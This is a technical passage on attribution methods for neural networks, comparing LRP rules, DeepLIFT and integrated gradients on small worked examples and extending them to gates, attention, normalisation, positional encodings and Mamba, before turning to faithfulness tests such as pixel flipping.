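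The gradient of such a network is a sum of terms that each contain only one slope, so averaging the gradient is the same as averaging each slope separately. The argument holds for any baseline and for both ReLU and smooth nonlinearities. It also explains why leaving the bias out of the denominators gave 5.5 and −0.5 in the small network, the same as integrated gradients. The neuron $h_2$ is on for three quarters of the line, which matches its factor of $3/4$.

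With more hidden layers, each path from an input to the output contains several slopes, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. To see the effect, add a third ReLU neuron to the small network and take its output as the score:

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 2).$$

At (2, 1) its output is 3. On the straight line from zero to this input, $h_1$ is always on, $h_2$ is on for the last three quarters, and $h_3$ is on for the last half. The gradient of the score is (3, 0) in that last half and zero before it, so integrated gradients attributes 3 to the first input and 0 to the second. DeepLIFT uses the factors 1, $3/4$ and $3/5$ for the three neurons. For the path through $h_2$ and $h_3$, it multiplies $3/4$ by $3/5$ and gets 0.45, but the correct average is 0.5 because both neurons are on for half of the line. For the path through $h_1$ and $h_3$, it gets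 0.6, but the correct average is again 0.5. DeepLIFT's attributions are therefore 3.3 and −0.3, which still add up to 3, so checking the total does not reveal the error.

The next table compares the methods on this network and on the other examples. The tanh example follows below.

| Network and input | Gradient times input | Basic rule | Biases left out of denominators | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
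|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without its bias, (2, 1) | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Small network, (2, 1) | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 5.5, −0.5 | 5.5, −0.5 | 5.5, −0.5 |
| Small network with $h_3$, (2, 1) | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 3.3, −0.3 | 3.3, −0.3 | 3, 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$, $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, $x = 2$ | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$, (3, 1) | 0.21, −0.07 | 1.45, −0.48 | 1.45, −0.48 | 1.45, −0.48 | 1.45, −0.48 |

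Deng and colleagues give DeepLIFT's rescale rule and integrated gradients the same formula in their framework of interaction effects. The shared formula can be correct for a network with a single hidden layer, but the row with $h_3$ shows that it is not correct for every deeper network.

In practice the error is often modest. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT stayed close to integrated gradients on most of their tasks, especially with simple models, and they recommend it as a faster approximation. The approximation failed on a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals, where DeepLIFT's attributions do not add up to the change in output.

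### A tanh unit

Among ReLU networks, the basic rule never leaves gradient times input, and it matches integrated gradients only when biases do not interfere. A tanh unit without a bias reverses this. Take $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 1), where the pre-activation is 2 and the output 0.964. The three factors are

$$\frac{\tanh 2}{2} = 0.482, \qquad \int_0^1 \tanh'(2t)\, dt = \frac{\tanh 2 - \tanh 0}{2} = 0.482, \qquad \tanh'(2) = 0.071 .$$

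The basic rule and integrated gradients both multiply the contributions 3 and −1 by 0.482, so their attributions add up to the output, 0.964. Gradient times input multiplies the contributions by 0.071, so its attributions add up to only 0.141.

Srinivas and Fleuret treat the missing part as another implicit bias. Near any point, a smooth nonlinearity is approximately a straight line, $g'(z)\,z$ plus a constant, and the constant here is 0.964 − 0.141 = 0.823. Gradient times input leaves this constant unexplained. The basic rule divides it among the inputs, because its factor can be written as

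$$\frac{g(z)}{z} = g'(z) + \frac{g(z) - g'(z)\,z}{z}.$$

So the basic rule passes on the implicit bias of a nonlinearity but not the explicit bias of a neuron, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline pass on both. This is why the basic rule gives the same result as integrated gradients on the tanh unit but not on the small network.

The match on the tanh unit extends to any network with one hidden layer, no biases, a linear output and nonlinearities with $g(0) = 0$. In deeper tanh networks, the basic rule still equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, but DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. In ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule equals integrated gradients at any depth, because each unit's slope is constant along the line from the zero baseline to the input, so averaging the gradient along that line doesn't change it.

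### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues charge LRP and DeepLIFT with violating implementation invariance. Both methods, they argue, replace gradients by slopes over finite steps, and such slopes do not obey the chain rule. The result can then depend on how a network breaks its function into steps. They illustrate this with two networks:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\bigr), \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

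When $x_1$ is at least 1, both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, and when it is smaller, both output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. The methods give these attributions:

| Method | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Biases left out of denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
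| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.13, −0.25 | 1.00, −0.25 |

The criticism is correct for LRP without biases in the denominators. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), the paper they cite, uses this version. Its epsilon rule divides by the sum of the weighted inputs alone.

The two sets of attributions differ because the bias of −1 is in different neurons. In $G$ it is in a neuron that receives only $x_1$, so the attribution to $x_1$ absorbs the whole bias and drops from 3 to 2. In $F$ it is in the top neuron, where it is divided in proportion to the contributions 3 and −1. This lowers the attribution to $x_1$ by 1.5 and raises the attribution to $x_2$ by 0.5.

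The basic rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks because it leaves the −1 with the bias, wherever the bias is in the network. The criticism does not apply to the basic rule on ReLU networks in general, because there the rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

The basic rule does not solve the saturation problem, with or without the biases, although Sundararajan and colleagues also credit LRP with solving it because a large finite step can get past a flat region. In the saturated network at $x = 2$, the hidden neuron outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the output, so with any positive $\varepsilon$ it receives no relevance to pass on to $x$. DeepLIFT fits their description better because it handles saturation but treats $F$ and $G$ differently.

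How much the violation matters depends on what the attributions are for. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could end at either set of parameters for incidental reasons, such as the random starting weights. Attributions meant to show how the output depends on the inputs should not vary for such reasons. For someone studying the network's internal computation, the difference between $F$ and $G$ matters, because one applies its threshold to $x_1$ alone and the other to the difference between the inputs.

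Unlike the basic rule, the epsilon rule gives $F$ and $G$ different relevances when $\varepsilon$ is not negligible. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the relevance of $x_1$ is 1.13 in $F$ and 1.00 in $G$, because the neuron that receives $x_1$ has a pre-activation of 3 in $F$ and 2 in $G$. The epsilon rule's map can therefore change when a bias moves from one neuron to another, as it does between $F$ and $G$, and it changes for the same reason when a layer is rescaled.

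## Rules for gates, attention and normalisation

The proof that the basic rule equals gradient times input assumes that no layer multiplies two signals together. Recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models multiply signals by gates or attention weights, and many also divide each signal by a scale computed from the signals themselves. The basic and epsilon rules divide relevance over a sum with fixed weights, so they don't cover products of signals. One could treat either factor as a fixed weight on the other with equal justification, but *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves that doing both in a matrix product passes on twice the relevance that arrived.

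### How the degree of a layer changes the total

Gradient times input has the same problem. Suppose every output $y_j$ of a layer is homogeneous of degree $k$ in the layer's inputs $x_i$. Differentiating $y_j(tx) = t^k y_j(x)$ with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial y_j/\partial x_i = k\, y_j$, and the chain rule then gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j} \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = k \sum_j y_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

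So the layer multiplies the total relevance by its degree. A ReLU layer without biases has degree 1 and leaves the total unchanged, while a product of two signals has degree 2 and doubles it. In a stack of ten layers that each multiply two weighted sums of the layer below, the total at the input would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the score.

Doubling all the inputs to a normalisation layer also doubles the scale it divides by, so the output doesn't change. Normalisation therefore has degree 0, and the total relevance below it is zero.

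The softmax is not homogeneous of any degree, because doubling the scores does not multiply every weight by the same power of 2. Scores of 1.10 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while scores of 2.20 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so one weight grows by a fifth and the other shrinks by more than half.

### Gates in recurrent networks

LRP first met this problem in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory along. Their gates are neurons with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. The memory $c_t$ at step $t$ is

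$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t,$$

where the gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays and the gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new signal $g_t$ enters.

In 2017, Leila Arras and others extended LRP to such networks with a rule that Arras and colleagues call signal-take-all. For a product of a gate $z_g$ and a signal $z_s$ with relevance $R_j$, it sets

$$R_s = R_j, \qquad R_g = 0 .$$

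The gate still influences the result, because it determines the size of the product in the sum above it. If the old memory and the new signal are both 2 and their gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 1.8 and 0.2, and the basic rule divides the relevance of $c_t$ in that ratio. But an input that affects the output only by opening or closing a gate gets no relevance.

The alternative is an equal split, $R_s = R_g = \tfrac12 R_j$, which *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* had already used in a similar form for customised LSTMs. Achtibat and colleagues derive a general version that gives each factor in a product of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance. One of their two derivations uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a factor's effect over all combinations of the other factors. With a baseline of zero, the product is zero if any factor is missing, so all factors have the same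 Shapley value.

To compare these rules, let the small network output $h_1 \cdot h_2$ instead of $2h_1 + h_2$. At the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons are 1 and 3, so the score is 3. Every LRP row in the table uses the basic rule for the layers below the product.

| Treatment of the product | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, 3 | 8, −1 | −1 | 6 |
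| All to $h_2$, with $h_1$ as the gate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | −1 | 3 |
| All to $h_1$, with $h_2$ as the gate | 3, 0 | 6, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Equal split | 1.5, 1.5 | 4, −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | – | 3.19, −0.19 | – | 3 |

All three repairs restore the correct total, but the relevance they assign to $x_2$ ranges from −3 to 2. Signal-take-all requires choosing which factor is the gate. An LSTM's architecture identifies the gate, but the two factors in this product play the same role, so the choice is arbitrary, and it determines the sign of $x_2$'s relevance.

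The equal split gives exactly half of gradient times input here, and it comes closest to integrated gradients. If $h_2$ had no bias, the output would be homogeneous of degree 2 and, by the result of Hesse and colleagues, the equal split and integrated gradients would both give 5 and −1 for a score of 4.

### Normalisation

Transformers use layer normalisation to keep signals at a steady size. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation:

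$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\eta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}} .$$

Papers usually call the small constant in the denominator $\epsilon$; it is $\eta$ here because it has nothing to do with the epsilon rule. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out what gradient times input does in this layer:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\eta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_j R(y_j).$$

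With a variance of 1 and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the relevance gets through. The division causes all of this loss, since subtracting the mean has degree 1 and conserves relevance.

Ali and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant. What remains is a weighted sum with fixed weights, to which the basic rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac1N)}{\sum_{k} x_{k}\,(\delta_{kj} - \tfrac1N)}\, R(y_j),$$

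where $N$ is the number of values that the layer averages over and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant denominator cancels out of the fraction.

RMSNorm, a variant common in newer language models, skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. Inserting it between the hidden layer and the output of the small network lowers the score from 5 to $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, because the hidden activations 1 and 3 have a root mean square of $\sqrt{5}$.

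| | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $x_1$, $x_2$ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.67, −0.67 | 0.89, −1.12 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Scale held constant | 0.89, 1.34 | 2.68, 0.00 | −0.45 | 2.24 |

Holding the scale constant gives the same map as without normalisation, divided by 2.24, and its total is correct. But it gives $x_2$ a relevance of zero, even though $x_2$ lowers the score, entirely by changing the scale. If $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0, the hidden activations become 2 and 1, their root mean square falls to 1.58, and the score rises to 3.16. Gradient times input gives $x_2$ the correct negative sign. The omission is probably less serious in a wide layer than with two neurons, because a single activation has less influence on the scale.

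Achtibat and colleagues arrive at the same treatment of the division through deep Taylor decomposition. They expand each output around the origin, where its derivative with respect to every input except the matching $x_i$ is zero. In the expansion, each output therefore depends only on $x_i$, which receives all of the output's relevance. This is called the identity rule. The expansion is a poor approximation because the slope at the origin is 1,000 when $\eta = 10^{-6}$. For inputs of ordinary size, the linear term is far too large, and a remainder of opposite sign cancels most of it. The rule assigns this remainder to $x_i$ as well. The derivation therefore explains why the rule is simple, but it gives little evidence that the scale's dependence on the other inputs is unimportant.

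### Attention with constant weights

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). An attention head lets each token collect information from the others. It computes a query vector for the collecting token and a key and a value vector for every token it can draw on. The scores are the products of the query with the keys, divided by a constant, and a softmax turns them into weights. The output $o$ is the weighted sum of the values:

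$$o = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

A token thus enters through its value and also through the weights. Ali and colleagues show how gradient times input breaks conservation here. If $x_i$ are the tokens that supply keys and values, $x'_j$ those that supply queries, and $y_j$ the outputs, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

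The covariance, with the attention weights as probabilities, measures whether tokens with high scores also have particular contents. Since the head computes the scores from those contents, the covariance will rarely be zero. Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, but both terms in their sum are covariances even without that assumption.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 4 and 8, with scores of 1.10 and 0 and therefore weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output, which we take as the quantity to explain, is 3 + 2 = 5. The covariance between scores and values under these weights is −0.82, because the token with the higher score has the lower value. Gradient times input assigns 3 and 2 to the values and −0.82 to the first score. Since that score is a product of query and key, the query and the first key each receive −0.82, or −1.65 together before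 rounding. The attributions to the values, query and keys therefore sum to 3.35 instead of 5.

The repair that Ali and colleagues propose is to hold the weights $p_i$ constant. The head then becomes a linear layer with the weights $p_i$, and the basic rule gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k}\, p_{kj}}\, R(y_j).$$

In the example, the values get relevance 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and the query and keys get none. This is the signal-take-all rule again, with the attention weight as the gate. Later papers use the name CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, when both the attention weights and the normalisation scale are treated as constants.

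### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves out the reason why a head attended to one token rather than another, and that it can't assign relevance to neurons that compute queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, passes relevance through the weights too. It treats the matrix product $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the values, as a sum of products. The epsilon rule divides the relevance among the summands, and each summand is then split equally between its factors:

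$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{jp},$$

with $\varepsilon$ taking the sign of $O_{jp}$. The same rule divides the relevance of a score between query and key.

For the softmax, they linearise the function at the actual scores. Its derivative is $\partial p_k/\partial s_i = p_i(1 - p_i)$ for $k = i$ and $-p_k p_i$ otherwise, which leads to

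$$R(s_i) = s_i \Bigl( R(p_i) - p_i \sum_k R(p_k) \Bigr).$$

In the two-token example, the values get relevances of 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights. The softmax rule turns the weights' 2.5 into $1.10 \cdot (1.5 - 0.75 \cdot 2.5) = -0.41$ for the first score and 0 for the second. The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score would shift attention to the smaller value. The values and scores now total 2.09. The remaining 2.91 stays with a bias term, the part of the softmax that the linear approximation doesn't attribute to any score.

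Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance because the softmax still outputs equal weights of $1/N$ when all scores are zero, so some of its output doesn't come from the scores and should not be credited to them. By contrast, they demand strict conservation for normalisation and products, which output zero for a zero input.

If one weight is close to 1, the expression in brackets is close to zero for every score, and half of the relevance that entered the head disappears. This half also disappears when all scores are zero. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but the relevances of the scores change from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. The sum is the same, but its division among tokens depends on an offset that does not affect the network's output.

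Earlier versions of LRP for transformers avoided the loss, either by giving each score all the relevance of its weight or by spreading the bias term evenly over the scores. Both approaches can give relevance to a score of exactly zero. The next step then divides by that score, and only $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite. In the example, the first approach gives the second score a relevance of 1. If that score is zero because contributions of 2 and −2 cancel, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ turns the 1 into messages of about two million and minus two million. Achtibat and colleagues saw this in the language model Llama 2, where relevances reached about $10^{15}$ with either approach and stayed between −4 and 4 with CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

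The same choices arise outside attention. Llama 2 multiplies two signals in its feed-forward layers, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x)$ and $W_2 x$, and mixture-of-experts models multiply each expert's output by a softmax weight. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Ali and colleagues didn't discuss such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to them by analogy, holding the nonlinear factor constant.

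In vision transformers they also replace the epsilon rule with a gamma rule in the convolution and in the linear layers outside attention, because the maps are noisy there. Activations in a transformer can be negative, so this version enlarges contributions instead of weights. For a positive pre-activation,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j ,$$

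and for a negative one, $z^-$ takes the place of $z^+$. This also corrects the z-plus rule's fault with negative logits, since for large $\gamma$ the negative relevance now goes to the neurons that lowered the logit.

### Constant factor or equal split

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating attention weights as constants again, at least in the middle and later layers. It uses leave-one-out, the change in the output when one input is removed, as the reference for judging LRP. Its two objections to AttnLRP concern products and the softmax.

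For products, they show that the equal split violates implementation invariance. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. The result depends on how the network groups the multiplications:

| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\, (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

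The third row uses the general rule of Achtibat and colleagues for $N = 3$, and it agrees with integrated gradients from a zero baseline. The fault therefore comes from applying the rule step by step, and a program that first merges nested products would avoid it. The leave-one-out values add up to 72, so no conserving rule can reproduce them, though a rule can match their proportions.

How much this matters for real models depends on the type of attention. Linear attention omits the softmax, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ and get the same output but different relevances. In standard attention, the softmax is applied between the two products, which fixes their order. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate the axiom.

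They object to the softmax rule on two grounds. First, when all scores are equal, attention is uniform by default and not because of evidence in the input, yet LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs. Second, when scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly uniform and the local slope is a poor guide to what would happen if a token were missing. The second point is a limit of any linearisation. The first is weaker against AttnLRP, whose softmax rule passes nothing to scores of zero and leaves that relevance with the bias term. You et al. write that the rule conserves relevance locally, but the two-token example shows that this is true only if one counts the bias. Arras et al. agree with Achtibat et al. that the rule doesn't conserve relevance between the scores and the weights.

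The disagreement arises partly because the two rules address different questions. Treating the attention weights as constant explains what information the head passed on, given where it attended. The equal split also tries to explain where it attended, but it relies on a 50:50 convention and a softmax step that leaks relevance. Even Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, because the rule they prefer there, z-plus on the linearised softmax, takes more computation.

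### Gradient times input with some factors held constant

None of these rules needs its own backward pass. Ali and colleagues point out that the software can treat attention weights and normalisation scales as constants when differentiating, the same method that gave the factor $g(z)/z$ for nonlinearities. In PyTorch, the function `detach()` does this.

Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for each rule and extend it to AttnLRP. In the table below, square brackets mark what the software treats as constant.

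| Layer | Modified computation | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ | Passes through unchanged |
| Product with a gate | $[z_g] \cdot z_s$ | All to the signal |
| Product, equal split | $\tfrac12 z_a z_b + [\tfrac12 z_a z_b]$ | Half to each factor |
| Layer normalisation | $(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]) \,/\, [\sqrt{\eta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}]$ | Basic rule for the centring |
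| Softmax in AttnLRP | No change | Rule above |

The proof for the equal split takes one line. Only the first half of the modified product has a derivative, so the gradient for $z_a$ is $\tfrac12 z_b\, \partial f/\partial y$, where $y = z_a z_b$. Multiplying by $z_a$ gives

$$R_a = \tfrac12\, z_a z_b\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = \tfrac12\, y\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = \tfrac12 R_y .$$

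When the gate is held constant, its gradient is zero and the gradient with respect to the signal is $z_g\, \partial f/\partial y$. Multiplying this by the signal $z_s$ gives the signal's relevance, $z_s z_g\, \partial f/\partial y = R_y$.

The softmax needs no change because the AttnLRP rule already is gradient times input for that layer. By the chain rule,

$$s_i \sum_k \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_k} = s_i \Bigl( p_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} - p_i \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_k} \Bigr),$$

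and each $p_k\, \partial f/\partial p_k$ is the relevance of a weight.

Ali and colleagues observe that holding factors constant can save time compared with the ordinary gradient, because the software skips the branches that lead through them. With this method, it is also easy to change one layer and forget another. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementations of LRP for transformers changed only the attention blocks and used the ordinary gradient for the nonlinearities in the feed-forward layers, so maps with the same label may come from different rules.

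*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this method on transformers that forecast time series and describes the result as equivalent to the epsilon rule up to a rescaling of each layer. This is accurate only when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, because a sizeable $\varepsilon$ damps each neuron by a different factor. It then averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many samples and uses this average in place of the average squared gradient. Relevance also grows with the size of the input, so the two measures can rank variables differently.

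### Positional encodings

Attention by itself doesn't account for token order, so transformers add information about position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier rules left this information out. They redefine the input as pairs of a token and its position, so that position can receive its own relevance.

In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$, the vector that represents the word itself. The epsilon rule for a sum then applies to each component:

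$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i).$$

If a component has an embedding value of 3, a position value of 1 and a relevance of 8, the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. The same rule applies to learned position vectors and to fixed ones made from sine and cosine waves. Bakish and colleagues treat the wave values as a precomputed table, so they don't have to propagate relevance through the sine and cosine functions.

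They prove that ignoring the position's share of relevance violates conservation, which is true if the embedding alone counts as the input. Ali and colleagues instead take the sum of embedding and position as the input, so no relevance is lost, but the map can't show how much of a token's relevance is due to its position.

Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation happens in every layer, so Bakish and colleagues set up a separate recipient for positional relevance in each one. They treat the rotation as a product of a matrix and a vector and apply AttnLRP's equal split. The rotation matrix $M_i$ at position $i$ receives half of what reaches the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and half of what reaches the rotated key $\tilde k_i$:

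$$R(M_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i).$$

This requires a method that sends relevance to queries and keys, so it can't work with constant attention weights.

The rotary rule is harder to justify than the additive one. It always gives half the relevance to the position, so even a rotation by zero degrees, which changes nothing, gets as much as the query. The rule also assigns relevance to single positions, but the scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens, since rotating all queries and keys by the same extra angle leaves the scores unchanged. Treating the rotation as a fixed weight matrix, as AttnLRP does by default, also conserves relevance. Bakish and colleagues argue from a simplified example that this treatment gives unfaithful results on tasks that depend strongly on position.

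To get one score per token, they add up the positive relevances of its embedding and of its positions in all layers and discard the negative ones. The final scores therefore don't add up to the logit, even though the rules for the individual layers conserve relevance.

### State-space models

State-space models process a sequence step by step, as LSTMs do, but with a linear update of their memory. Mamba, the best-known architecture of this kind, makes the coefficients of the update depend on the input, so that the model can select what to remember:

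$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) start from gradient times input and look for the layers where conservation fails. They find three: the SiLU nonlinearity, the state-space update, and a gate that multiplies the update's output. They correct the SiLU nonlinearity with the factor $g(z)/z$.

For the update, they compare the relevance of two groups of signals that should have the same total. The current input and the old memory form one group. The new memory and the previous output, which the old memory also feeds, form the other. With $\theta_t$ for the coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$, gradient times input gives

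$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t} \left( \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}\, x_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\, h_{t-1} \right).$$

The last term exists only because the coefficients depend on the signals. Holding the coefficients constant removes it and leaves an ordinary linear recurrence, in which every input's share can be read off. After three steps the output is

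$$y_3 = C_3 \left( A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3 \right).$$

With $A_t = 0.5$, $B_t = C_t = 1$ and the inputs 4, 2 and 1, all three terms equal 1, so the output is 3 and each input gets a relevance of 1. Like treating attention weights as constants, this rule does not account for how the coefficients were computed. If the last input lowered $A_3$ from 1 to 0.5, that change reduced the output from 5 to 3, but the input's relevance is still 1.

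Rezaei Jafari and colleagues choose the equal split for the gate. Holding one factor constant would conserve relevance just as well, but they argue that the split stays closer to the direction of the gradient. In the table for $h_1 \cdot h_2$, the equal split halves every entry of gradient times input and so keeps their proportions, while holding one factor constant removes one path. The same argument would also count against constant coefficients in the update, where they accept the loss of a path. The main support for the equal split at the gate is therefore their comparison of the two versions.

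MambaLRP uses the normalisation rule of Ali and colleagues and, in convolutions, variants of the gamma rule. It computes relevance as gradient times input while holding the marked factors constant. The relevance scores sum to the model's output, except for the part absorbed by the biases.

### One rule per operation

So far, someone has had to decide which modules need which rule for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove this step with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for elementary operations such as addition or matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP traverses the same graph. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 architectures, including Mamba, without model-specific code.

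The graph stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but a rule that divides relevance in proportion to them needs their values. In such cases DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches nodes whose stored data let it recover a value. It repeats the forward operations from there to reconstruct $a$ and $b$, calculates the postponed relevances, and applies the rules of the nodes it passed on the way. A promise may depend on other promises, and skip connections can leave promises waiting for each other, so the program has to pause some branches and return to them later.

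Modified gradients avoid this difficulty because the gradient passes through an addition unchanged and is multiplied by the activations only once, at the input. This works only for rules that can be written as a modified gradient, whereas promises also work for other rules.

For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\, R_c .$$

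This is the absolute-value formula that Bach and colleagues gave as a counterexample in 2015. It gives relevance of the same sign to terms that raise the sum and terms that lower it, whereas the basic rule would give them opposite signs. Transformers add signals at every skip connection, so the choice between the two rules affects the whole relevance map.

DynamicLRP works at the level of individual operations, which also restricts its choice of rule for products. A multiplication node receives two arrays, and nothing in the node identifies either one as a gate. Signal-take-all therefore needs information about the architecture that DynamicLRP aims to do without. The equal split works at any multiplication node, but the relevance it assigns depends on how the program groups its multiplications.

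## Faithfulness tests on convolutional and recurrent networks

A rule can conserve relevance exactly and still describe the network badly, as the absolute-value formula of Bach and colleagues showed. Faithfulness tests therefore compare an attribution map with independent evidence, such as the change in the score when features are removed, or the features known in advance to be relevant to a task.

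### Removing features in order of relevance

The oldest test removes features one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records the score after each step. Bach and colleagues did this by flipping the pixels of black-and-white digits, which is why the test is called pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs and summarised the curve in one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

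$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \bigr) \Bigr\rangle .$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test inputs. If the map ranks the important features first, the score drops early and the AOPC is large.

In the small network at (2, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 1, and then setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 0. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. Setting $x_2$ to zero first gives scores of 5, 5 and 0 and an AOPC of 1.67. The basic rule (6 and 0), the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ (2.92 and 0.42) and the z-plus rule (3.5 and 1.5) all rank $x_1$ first, so each gets an AOPC of 3. Pixel flipping depends only on the order of the features, so it cannot distinguish these maps.

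The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. With a replacement value of 2 instead of 0, the small network's score stays at 5 throughout, and every removal order gets an AOPC of 0. For images, experimenters have used black, random noise, the mean colour, blurring and inpainting, which fills the gap from its surroundings. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which tests attributions for a state-space vision model, uses the mean colour, then repeats the comparison with blurred pixels because the choice can affect the result.

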